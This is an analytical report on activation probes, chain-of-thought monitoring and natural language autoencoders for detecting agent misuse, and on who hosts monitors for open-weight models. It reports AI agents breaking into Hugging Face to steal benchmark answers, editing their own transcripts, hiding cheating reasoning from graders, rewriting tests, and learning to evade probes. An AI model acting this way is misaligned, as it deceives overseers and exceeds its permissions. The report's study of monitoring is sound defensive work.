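To keep test data separate from training data, the team set aside 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because they reused requests from the training data, leaving 436. Some of the test sets are small as a result. The error rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 such conversations. The probe the team selected for further work flagged 11% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20%, a difference of only five conversations.

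To rank the classifiers, the team took a weighted average of the nine error rates, using the weights described earlier: 50 for each false-positive rate on ordinary text, 2 for each false-positive rate on hard negatives and 5 for each rate of missed attacks. However, the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. A weight of 5 would raise the error from 2.04% to about 3.1% for Flash and from 2.64% to about 4.2% for the selected probe, so Flash ranks ahead of the probe with either weight.

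With the weights that match the published totals, ordinary text accounts for 88% of the score, so a classifier can miss a large share of attacks and still have an error of 2 or 3%. This weighting makes sense for a product with a huge number of honest users, but an error of 2.64% does not imply that a probe catches 97% of attacks.

### Probes and prompted models

The team compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The table gives six of the figures for nine of the classifiers, in order of weighted error.

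| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.8% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
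| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.0% | 2.53% |
| Attention with rolling means (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

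The best probes did better than Flash Lite and slightly worse than Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. According to the study's text, one version of the rolling-means probe outperforms all the language models, but the results table gives that version an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The error margins are wide enough that the order of the top few classifiers could easily change in another test.

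The gap between the best probes and the simplest ones is much more certain. The team repeatedly resampled its 100 training runs of each design, and the selected probe and AlphaEvolve's final design each beat both linear probes in every resample. The selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, so there is no reason to prefer either.

To see whether better prompts would help the language models, the team wrote eight alternatives to its original prompt. None reduced both false flags and missed attacks, and most reduced one but increased the other.

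The study also measured this tradeoff between false flags and missed attacks in a real probe. The team first tried a lower weight on missed attacks, and the selected design flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With a higher weight, it flagged 0.7% and missed 9%.

### Where the probes failed

Long inputs caused the worst failures. The plain attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, although the harmful request was usually just as explicit in both. The linear probe with a moving average caught almost all the long attacks but flagged 13.5% of the long harmless inputs and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The language model Flash Lite also did poorly on long inputs, missing more than half of the attacks.

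The rolling-means probe and AlphaEvolve's design largely solved this problem, at least for these inputs. But every long attack in the test contained a short harmful request in one place, with whole repositories of code before it, after it or on both sides, which suits a rule based on the highest-scoring passage. An attack spread thinly over hours of an agent's work could be harder for the same probe to detect, and the study includes no such test.

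The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, almost twice as many as Flash. These attacks are the part of the test that most resembles an agent's session, because the harm becomes clear only over several turns. The high miss rate may be partly due to the training data, which included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but mainly because it flagged most long conversations about security.

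The selected probe did worst on attacks disguised as stories, missing 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. On ready-made jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. A probe can therefore be more or less robust than a language model, depending on the attack, and an attacker only needs to find a kind it often misses.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their own test probably understates the problem, because a skilled person with time and feedback would probably do better than the single attempts in the final test set. They included only single attempts because they had built an automated attacker that could learn from its failures, and it did no better than one that started afresh each time.

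The failures all came from differences between training and use. The team also tried the same designs on 12 public datasets, including ones on ethics and news topics, where the test examples resembled the training examples. On those datasets, the plain attention probe was as good as any other design. A probe's score on data like its training data is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a customer's traffic.

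### The Gemini cascade

The cascade of the selected probe and Flash, described earlier, had a lower error than either alone, but the study gives inconsistent figures for its cost. In one place it reports that the best cascade sends 8% of cases to Flash, which would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything if those cases were of average length. Elsewhere it puts the cost at about a fiftieth, and an appendix gives the share sent to Flash as roughly 3%. The saving is large by any of these figures. The improvement in accuracy over Flash alone is less certain, because the two error margins overlap.

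Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending, even though the team ignored part of Pro's cost. Customers who pay for a premium model to review flags should check that it makes fewer mistakes on them than a cheaper model.

### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic asked how large a separate classifier would have to be to match one that reuses the main model's activations. They trained both kinds on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them meant to elicit information about biological weapons. For harmful test examples, they used about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier system.

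A linear probe with a moving average did about as well as a separate model that needed 2% of the main model's computation. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate model tested, which needed 0.6%. A copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier with the other layers left unchanged, did about as well as a separate model that needed 25%, while adding only one layer's computation. In Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, that would be roughly 1%. This is far more than a probe needs, but a retrained layer may be a good option for a customer who finds a probe too weak.

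The retrained layer did much worse than fully trained classifiers on examples like those in training, but matched them on the real test. The researchers think that building on a larger model helped it with unfamiliar prompts. If they had compared the classifiers only on data like the training data, they would have chosen the wrong one.

The classifiers in that study saw only prompts, and nobody had tried to attack them directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* fills both gaps. Its probe reads every layer of the model and scores the response as the model generates it. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

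About 1.4% of attacks got past Anthropic's probe. It beat the smaller of two separately trained language models and almost matched the larger, which the researchers built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, so the Gemini team might have had better results by reading more than one layer. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate models did. The researchers could not see this problem from the ordinary conversations they used to set the threshold.

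The larger separate model's mistakes overlapped less with the probe's than with the smaller model's. Averaging the larger model's scores with the probe's therefore worked better than averaging them with the smaller model's, even though the probe takes almost no compute. This is probably the best published evidence that activations add to what a second model can get from the text.

Anthropic then ran the complete cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025, with refusals turned off. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the cascade would have refused 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at about 1%, a small fraction of what its first system needed.

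Goodfire's false-positive rate is coincidentally also 5.5%, but it is measured per session, while Anthropic's is per exchange. If errors were independent, a monitor with Anthropic's rate would flag at least one exchange in about 90% of harmless forty-exchange sessions. Goodfire's rate is therefore much harder to achieve at the same detection rate.

The two Anthropic percentages also show that the second stage dismissed at least 99% of what the probe sent it. In the earlier example with one attack in 1,000 sessions, about 62% of the confirmed flags would be real attacks if Goodfire's second model dismissed 99% of the false flags. But Anthropic trained its second stage for one subject and let the probe's score count for slightly more than half of the final decision. Goodfire has not said whether its second model sees the probe's score.

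### Two different results on determined attackers

Anthropic's result against people who adapted their attacks looks much better than Google DeepMind's. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the complete system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Testers found too few serious weaknesses to establish exactly how much the probe helped. At the rate for Anthropic's older system, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The attempts also weren't independent, and the testers' questions and rewards differed between rounds.

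Much of the difference between the two laboratories' results probably comes from what they counted. Anthropic counted an attack on its system as a serious weakness only if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and produced detailed answers, while Google DeepMind counted every missed prompt. Anthropic's system also covered a narrower subject. Few honest users ask for the details of a chemical weapon, but many ask for code that an attacker could also use, so a company can set a stricter threshold for weapons than for hacking. Anthropic's system could also catch an attack from the response when the prompt had looked innocent.

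Published work therefore gives more reason for optimism about weapons misuse than about the other two behaviors Goodfire monitors. The Gemini results are a closer comparison for hacking, and they give little reason to expect that a probe will stop someone who keeps trying.

### Training on the customer's own text

A customer may be able to reduce the effects of distribution shift by adding a few examples from its own traffic. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how much this helps. Co-author Ekdeep Singh Lubana lists Goodfire among his affiliations.

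Their probes detect conversations in which a mistake by the model could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. This differs from catching attackers, since most people with high-stakes questions are honest. The team had GPT-4o write the training examples, then trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations involving tools.

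The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be good enough alone if false flags directly affected users.

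Adding 32 labeled examples from the collection in question clearly improved the probes. With more examples, they outperformed the best prompted language model, which had 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on both the synthetic data and the new examples did better than probes trained only on the new examples, even when there were 256 of those. The comparison with language models is somewhat unfair, since the team didn't train those models on the new examples.

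A customer could try retraining Goodfire's monitors on 32 labeled examples, half of them harmful, if Goodfire allowed it. Labeling 32 short conversations takes a few hours. Agent sessions take much longer to judge, and few customers will have 16 real intrusions to use as the harmful examples.

The best way to combine token scores also differed from the Gemini study. Attention probes and simple averages did best, and the maximum of rolling means did worse on most of the collections. The team suggests that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its text, so a rule that picks out one passage loses the context. Whether one passage is enough to identify hacking may depend on the session. An obviously malicious command can be recognized by itself, but the login with a borrowed password is wrong only because of what came before.

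Some of the mistakes show that the probe was partly responding to particular words rather than to the stakes. It rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because the question mentioned an emergency exit. When the team removed the word "emergency," the rating fell. The team had already removed training examples that a simple word count could classify, so such filtering doesn't completely solve the problem.

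GPT-4o also labeled both the training and test data, after the team discarded ambiguous cases. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels, but error rates on unclear conversations are probably higher than reported.

A customer with no labeled examples could start with individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons, partly from automated descriptions of what each one responds to. This needs no training because the neurons are already in the model. They found that trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than neurons do, which suggests using neurons for a new kind of misuse only until somebody has labeled enough examples to train a probe.

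### What carries over to Goodfire's monitors

These studies used Gemini, Claude and Llama models, and in all three a small classifier on the activations could compete with a language model that cost thousands of times more. The same is probably true for Kimi K3. Combining a probe with a second model also helped in all three, so Goodfire's basic design is sound.

The Gemini probes' error rates do not apply to Goodfire's monitors, because the Gemini probes classify what a user sends, while Goodfire's monitors check an agent at every step. Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study whether a probe can flag a session partway through. A user who wants help with an attack usually has to describe it in the prompt, but an agent's next command may be a few characters long, and its purpose may appear only in the model's earlier reasoning or not at all.

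Agents also read a lot of text that neither the user nor the model wrote. An agent cleaning up after an intrusion may open the intruder's scripts and logs, which are full of harmful commands. A probe trained on prompts associates such text with bad intent, because in its training data the user had sent it. It could flag the whole session even though the agent was doing what it should. To avoid this, Goodfire would need training sessions in which an agent reads malicious text for legitimate reasons.

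Anthropic's later probe is closer to Goodfire's product because it scores responses during generation. But its offline test covered exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, and an agent's session can be many times longer. The test also dealt with weapons, where a harmful response usually contains harmful information, whereas the harm in an intrusion comes from what a command does to a particular machine.

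None of these studies tested a model that misbehaves on its own. In all of them, the harmful examples came from users or imitated them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic made monitoring from activations one of its interpretability team's priorities in December 2026. But these results provide almost no evidence about whether a probe would detect an agent that uses a password it found or quietly rewrites a test, and they include no comparable figures for reward hacking.

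The selected Gemini probe caught 91% of short attacks and 74% of multi-turn ones while flagging 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Goodfire's monitors flag a larger share of harmless sessions and have more text in which to find evidence, so their higher detection rate of 93% is plausible. But the Gemini probe's detection rate varied from 58% to 98% across five kinds of attack, with the same weights and threshold. The rate measured in a single test could therefore vary as widely, depending on which attacks the testers included.

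## Internal signals compared with written reasoning, and how training affects both

When a model misbehaves on its own, its written reasoning is the obvious place to look for the cause. Most current models work through a task in text, called the chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text and alert someone if it describes a plan to cheat or break into a system. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Activations are worth reading mainly if they add to the evidence in the text.

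### What a model leaves out of its written reasoning

A model doesn't have to write down everything it computes. The agent in the earlier example might write only that it will log in to the backup machine and check the disk. This would look like a routine repair to a monitor that hadn't also read the file where the agent found the password.

Newer models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI measured a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. One reason may be recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes a token through some of its layers more than once and so does more work without writing anything. Forkast reports that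 Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that, in one of OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing." In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz considers this alarming because OpenAI relies mainly on this method.

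However, a model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A long intrusion probably takes too much planning to leave no trace in the text, but a model needs almost no planning to use a password found in a file.

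IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found at least one training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its cheating from a grader but left this out of its scratchpad. A monitor that read only the scratchpad would have missed that reasoning, though one that also checked the model's actions might still have caught the cheating.

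### The Hugging Face breach

The best argument for monitoring written reasoning comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke in to get the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark they were being tested on. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the agents reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face hosted the benchmark's answers, and uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on its servers. They then collected login credentials, reached the production database and read the answer key. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July.

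OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor on these agents. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now deploys would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote a lot while planning the attack. But replaying a known attack doesn't show how often the monitor would flag harmless sessions, or what the security team would have done about the alert.

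The second question matters here because OpenAI had earlier warnings, and a probe would not have fixed how it handled them. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing some warning signs and failing to act on others.

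Written reasoning also helped investigators afterward. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. An investigator can quote a transcript and compare it with server records, which isn't possible with a probe's score.

But METR also found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts, and had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, though METR couldn't rule out more skillful edits that it had missed. A monitor that reads text or activations as the model produces them avoids this problem, but activations recomputed later from an edited transcript would reflect the edits.

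Nobody knows whether a probe would have caught the attack. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

A company can also run a reasoning monitor and a probe together and act on a flag from either. As with a cascade, this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 20% still do. Running both can also increase false flags. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions, together they flag up to 2%.

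### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its builders chose in advance. A hacking probe might give a low score to an agent that plans to delete a customer's backups without breaking into anything. *LatentQA* addresses this limitation by training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training required a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers.

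Natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations without labels for what the activations mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one token's activations at one layer and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. If $x$ is the original list of activations, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

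$$\lVert x-R(z)\rVert^2=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(x_k-R(z)_k\right)^2$$

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training rewards the verbalizer for including it. The team measures the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert x-R(z)\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Always guessing that average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they lose 20–40% of the variation, which could include a faint sign of bad intent.

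The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To make it readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. The verbalizer still makes things up, as when it was given the model's activations during a couplet about a hungry rabbit and wrote that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket." The general theme of its descriptions is usually right, and a claim that recurs across several neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.

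The researchers also checked whether the descriptions reflect anything the model uses. In one description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This changed how the model ended the couplet about half the time.

These descriptions can reveal suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

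A model can also represent something without acting on it. An agent might recognize that a password belongs to someone else and therefore decide not to use it. Researchers can test whether an internal state affects behavior by changing that state. Henry describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took the harmful action in none of 100 test scenarios. When researchers weakened the activations associated with suspecting a test, the rate rose to 8–9% in the worst cases. Random changes to the activations had no such effect.

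Anthropic's later audit of Mythos 5.2 counted only cases where internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice. It found this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A monitor for agents would have a similar problem if it flagged suspicious thoughts without checking what the agent did next.

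Translation also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 700-token response would take 210,000 tokens, while describing only the five tokens with the highest probe scores would take 1,500. A sensible system would therefore run a probe on every token and translate activations only around the ones it flags. The translations would also give reviewers a possible explanation to check. Goodfire has not said whether its second model receives anything like them.

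In May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical to run these autoencoders on every token of a long transcript. By December, Lindsey reported that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic's own test supports this caution. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation, then had an AI auditor look for it. The auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts without the autoencoder, and still only 12–15% with it.

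### Probes as training rewards

A company may also want to use a detector of bad behavior to train the behavior away, as Goodfire did in its work on hallucinations. Balsam and McGrath explain this work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire first had Gemini 2.5 with web search check a collection of a model's statements, then trained a probe on the results. It used the probe during training because running the same checks throughout would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

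When the probe flagged a statement, the software inserted words such as "wait, let me check that," and the model often corrected itself. Goodfire also used the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Goodfire reported that hallucinations fell by half, but McGrath said the inserted words accounted for a lot of the improvement, so the reward probably caused only part of it.

Critics worry that a model trained this way will learn to hide the signal and keep the behavior. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, recounted that OpenAI had found this with written reasoning. When researchers punished a model for writing about plans to cheat, it cheated less at first, but with more training it cheated again and no longer wrote about it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training against either written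 reasoning or interpretability signals makes them substantially less useful for monitoring. As the title suggests, developers can also train against them by accident.

If a probe flags fewer sessions after training, a separate check for cheating is needed to tell whether the model cheats less or the probe misses more. Suppose a model cheats in 100 sessions and the probe flags 90 of them, but after training the probe flags only nine. The model may now cheat in ten sessions, with the probe still catching 90%, or it may still cheat in 100, with the probe missing 91.

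Some evidence from another kind of training suggests that hiding is common. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous information about hacking, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

Goodfire's reply is that the details of the training decide whether a model learns to hide. The worst approach is to let training follow the probe's gradient, which shows exactly how to change each activation to lower the score. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and score $s=w\cdot x+b$, moving the activations a distance $\delta$ against the weights gives

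$$w\cdot\left(x-\delta\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)+b=s-\delta\lVert w\rVert$$

If $\lVert w\rVert$ is 4, a move of 2 lowers the score from +6 to −2. In Llama 3.3 70B, the activations could stay the same in the other 8,191 dimensions, and the model could keep making the same false statements. McGrath called this approach "extremely bad" and said it failed immediately when researchers at FAR AI, a safety research organization, tried it.

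Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. In simplified form, the reward for a text $y$ is

$$r(y)=-p\left(x_{\text{frozen}}(y)\right)$$

where $x_{\text{frozen}}(y)$ is the frozen copy's activations when it reads the text, and $p$ is the probe's estimate that the text contains a hallucination. The activations of the model in training don't appear in the formula, so changing them has no effect on the reward unless the text also changes. The model could still learn to word false statements in a way that the frozen copy doesn't recognize as false. McGrath argued that, in this case, it was easier for the model to stop making them.

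The results give him limited support. Goodfire could check statements independently with Gemini and web search, and it never saw the model learn to fool the probe. When training went on too long, the model became incoherent before the probe stopped working. Labenz said Goodfire had reported success over billions of tokens, though McGrath agreed the method might still fail at a larger scale. According to Balsam, FAR AI found various setups in which models did learn to hide.

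Hallucinations are also an unusually favorable case, because a search engine can often settle whether a statement is true, but not whether an agent knew it had no permission to use a password. Cheating is also a harder case because it can earn a higher reward than honest work. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web.

Suppose an agent gets 1 point if its program passes the tests. Honest work passes 30% of the time, and rewriting the tests always works. If a flag from the probe subtracts 1 point and honest work is never flagged, honest work earns 0.3 points on average, flagged cheating earns 0 and unflagged cheating earns 1. The penalty makes honest work score better than flagged cheating, but unflagged cheating still scores highest. McGrath's general advice is to avoid "fighting" the training process and change what it rewards.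 In this example, developers could prevent the agent from editing the tests, so that this kind of cheating would no longer earn points.

Goodfire recommends against using these methods on the most advanced models for now. McGrath would first want serious tests of whether auditors could still find hidden problems in a model trained this way. Balsam said he wouldn't try to make a model less deceptive with current methods, and that developers may need to rule them out permanently for some behaviors. He also pointed out that Goodfire sells monitors and would damage its own business if it made models impossible to monitor. That gives the company a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't help if Goodfire didn't notice in time that a model could no longer be monitored. Goodfire also withholds some of its methods for safety and commercial reasons, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

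### Keeping a monitor separate from training

A model doesn't learn to evade a probe used only for monitoring, because the model's parameters don't change in response to the probe's flags. Anthropic has used internal signals this way during training. Its system card for Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of activations in reinforcement learning transcripts. Attackers may still find ways around a monitor.

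A monitor can affect training even when its score is never used as a reward. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a model and releases the one the monitor flags least. That version might behave best, or the monitor might be missing its bad behavior. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed reward hacking can favor models that misbehave in less visible ways.

The risk depends partly on how much information from the probe reaches training. Using the probe to choose one of eight versions conveys at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits. A reinforcement learning run with 100,000 rewards, each either "flagged" or "not flagged," can convey up to 100,000 bits. The table compares five ways of using a probe.

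| Use of the probe | What reaches training | How flags could fall while the behavior continues |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Nothing | No route through training |
| Choosing among eight versions | At most 3 bits | The chosen version happens to evade the probe |
| Reward from a frozen copy | A score for the text | The model changes its wording |
| Reward from the model's own activations | A score for the activations | The model changes its wording or its activations |
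| Gradient through the probe | A direction for changing every activation | The activations shift slightly while the text stays the same |

A customer who runs Kimi K3 unmodified and uses Goodfire's monitors only to flag sessions is in the first row. The customer would leave that row by removing the flagged sessions and fine-tuning the model on the rest. The remaining sessions could include cheating that the probe missed, and the model could learn from those examples. A drop in flags after such training would not prove that the model has improved.

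## Who runs the monitors when model weights are public

Only someone who controls the software running a model can install an internal monitor. For a closed model, that is normally the developer, which can monitor every request and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control over copies that others run when it publishes the weights. Moonshot can monitor Kimi K3 on its own service, but not on machines run by Baseten or an intruder.

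Open models are now capable enough that it matters who runs the monitors. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a leading index of AI ability were closed on 1 September 2026, but the next four were open. Mozilla also estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. If hacking ability follows a similar schedule, within months people will be able to use open models, without a monitor, for the kinds of hacking that closed laboratories monitor for today.

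| Where Kimi K3 runs | Who can install an internal monitor | How a user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot | Use another host |
| A hosting company such as Baseten | The host | Leave the monitor off if it is optional, or use another host |
| Chips rented from a cloud company | The person renting them | Not install one |
| The user's own machines | The user | Not install one |

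Few people own hardware that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most users go through a host, where one monitor can cover many of them. But an intruder can rent suitable chips for a few hours and run the model without a monitor, or run a smaller open model on cheaper hardware.

Switching hosts is even easier, because Hugging Face lets developers run open models, including Kimi K3, through whichever provider they prefer. Suppose the hosts that handle 90% of Kimi K3's traffic all used a monitor that detects 93% of intrusions. If agents that go wrong during ordinary work were spread evenly across the traffic, the monitors would detect about 84% of their intrusions. But attackers who knew which hosts had monitors could all move to the other 10%, where the monitors would detect none of their intrusions.

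Goodfire offers its monitors to Baseten's customers, who decide whether to turn them on and what happens when one flags something. A company can use them to catch harmful behavior by its own users or agents, but a customer who rents Kimi K3 to attack someone has no reason to turn them on. To protect the public from such customers, the host would have to monitor all its customers.

### The partnership with Base Labs and Hugging Face

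In September 2026, Goodfire entered a safety partnership with Hugging Face and Base Labs, Baseten's research group. The partnership makes sense because Goodfire can build probes, Baseten runs the servers where probes have to operate, and many developers get their open models from Hugging Face.

Base Labs' *Our research agenda* includes a plan to build a "safety stack" for open models. Base Labs argues that many organizations hesitate to use these models because they don't trust them. It wants to address problems such as censorship and trigger words, which set off unwanted behavior when they appear in a prompt. It also plans to use constitutional alignment, which means training a model to follow written principles. Such training changes the weights, so it benefits anyone who downloads the improved model, whereas a monitor protects only the servers that run it.

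The partners may disagree about how much to publish. Base Labs' *A note from the lab* lists publishing without exception as its first commitment, while Goodfire withholds some of its methods. If the partners released the weights of a probe that detects hacking, any host could install it, but attackers could also fine-tune their own copy of the model until the probe no longer reacted, then upload that copy to a host that accepts customers' models. The partners could reduce this risk by publishing the training method and test results but keeping the deployed probes private.

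### Does responsibility lie with whoever runs the compute?

Balsam argues that whoever runs the compute is responsible. The practical case for this is good, because after release the developer can't see or stop what people do with the model, but the host can. The host also usually knows who is paying.

But several parties may "run the compute" for one session. In the earlier example, one company might own the chips, a second might rent them and operate the inference server, and the developer's employer might run the agent. Only the second company can easily read the activations, because the chip owner would have to break into its customer's software and the employer only exchanges text with the server. Balsam's principle is therefore most convincing for the company that operates the server.

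Existing law gives the principle limited support. The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models mainly on the model's provider rather than on a company that only hosts it. The EU's Digital Services Act shields hosting services from liability for illegal content they don't know about and rules out any general duty to monitor. It is unsettled whether running a language model counts as hosting under that law, because the server produces new text as well as storing what users send.

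The US Supreme Court ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep the group behind it off their services. A host that knows only that some of its customers are probably criminals could make a similar argument, but the argument would be weaker if a monitor had flagged a particular intrusion and the host had ignored it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a host not to monitor at all. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by protecting hosts that monitor in good faith, as the Digital Services Act partly does.

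Contracts are more useful here. A host's terms of service can forbid intrusions and reserve the right to run monitors and suspend accounts, but they don't oblige the host to monitor. A large customer, such as a bank, could create that obligation by refusing to sign unless the contract requires monitoring.

Hosts could reasonably object to a general duty to run monitors. The probes are cheap, but false flags could drive customers to a competitor. Security firms would probably leave first, because their legitimate work looks most like an attack. A host would also need separate probes for each model it offers. Baseten's catalog on Hugging Face includes DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2 as well as Kimi K3, but Goodfire's published test covers only Kimi K3. A duty that applied to every host would at least stop customers from leaving for a less careful competitor. It would have to cover hosts in other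 countries too, and it still wouldn't reach people who run the model themselves.

### What customers give up in privacy

Hosts can already learn a lot about their customers. Base Labs says it is an advantage that Baseten sees the "full spectrum of tasks" people use language models for, and plans to build benchmarks from this information. A customer might accept statistics about its tasks but object to someone reading its source code.

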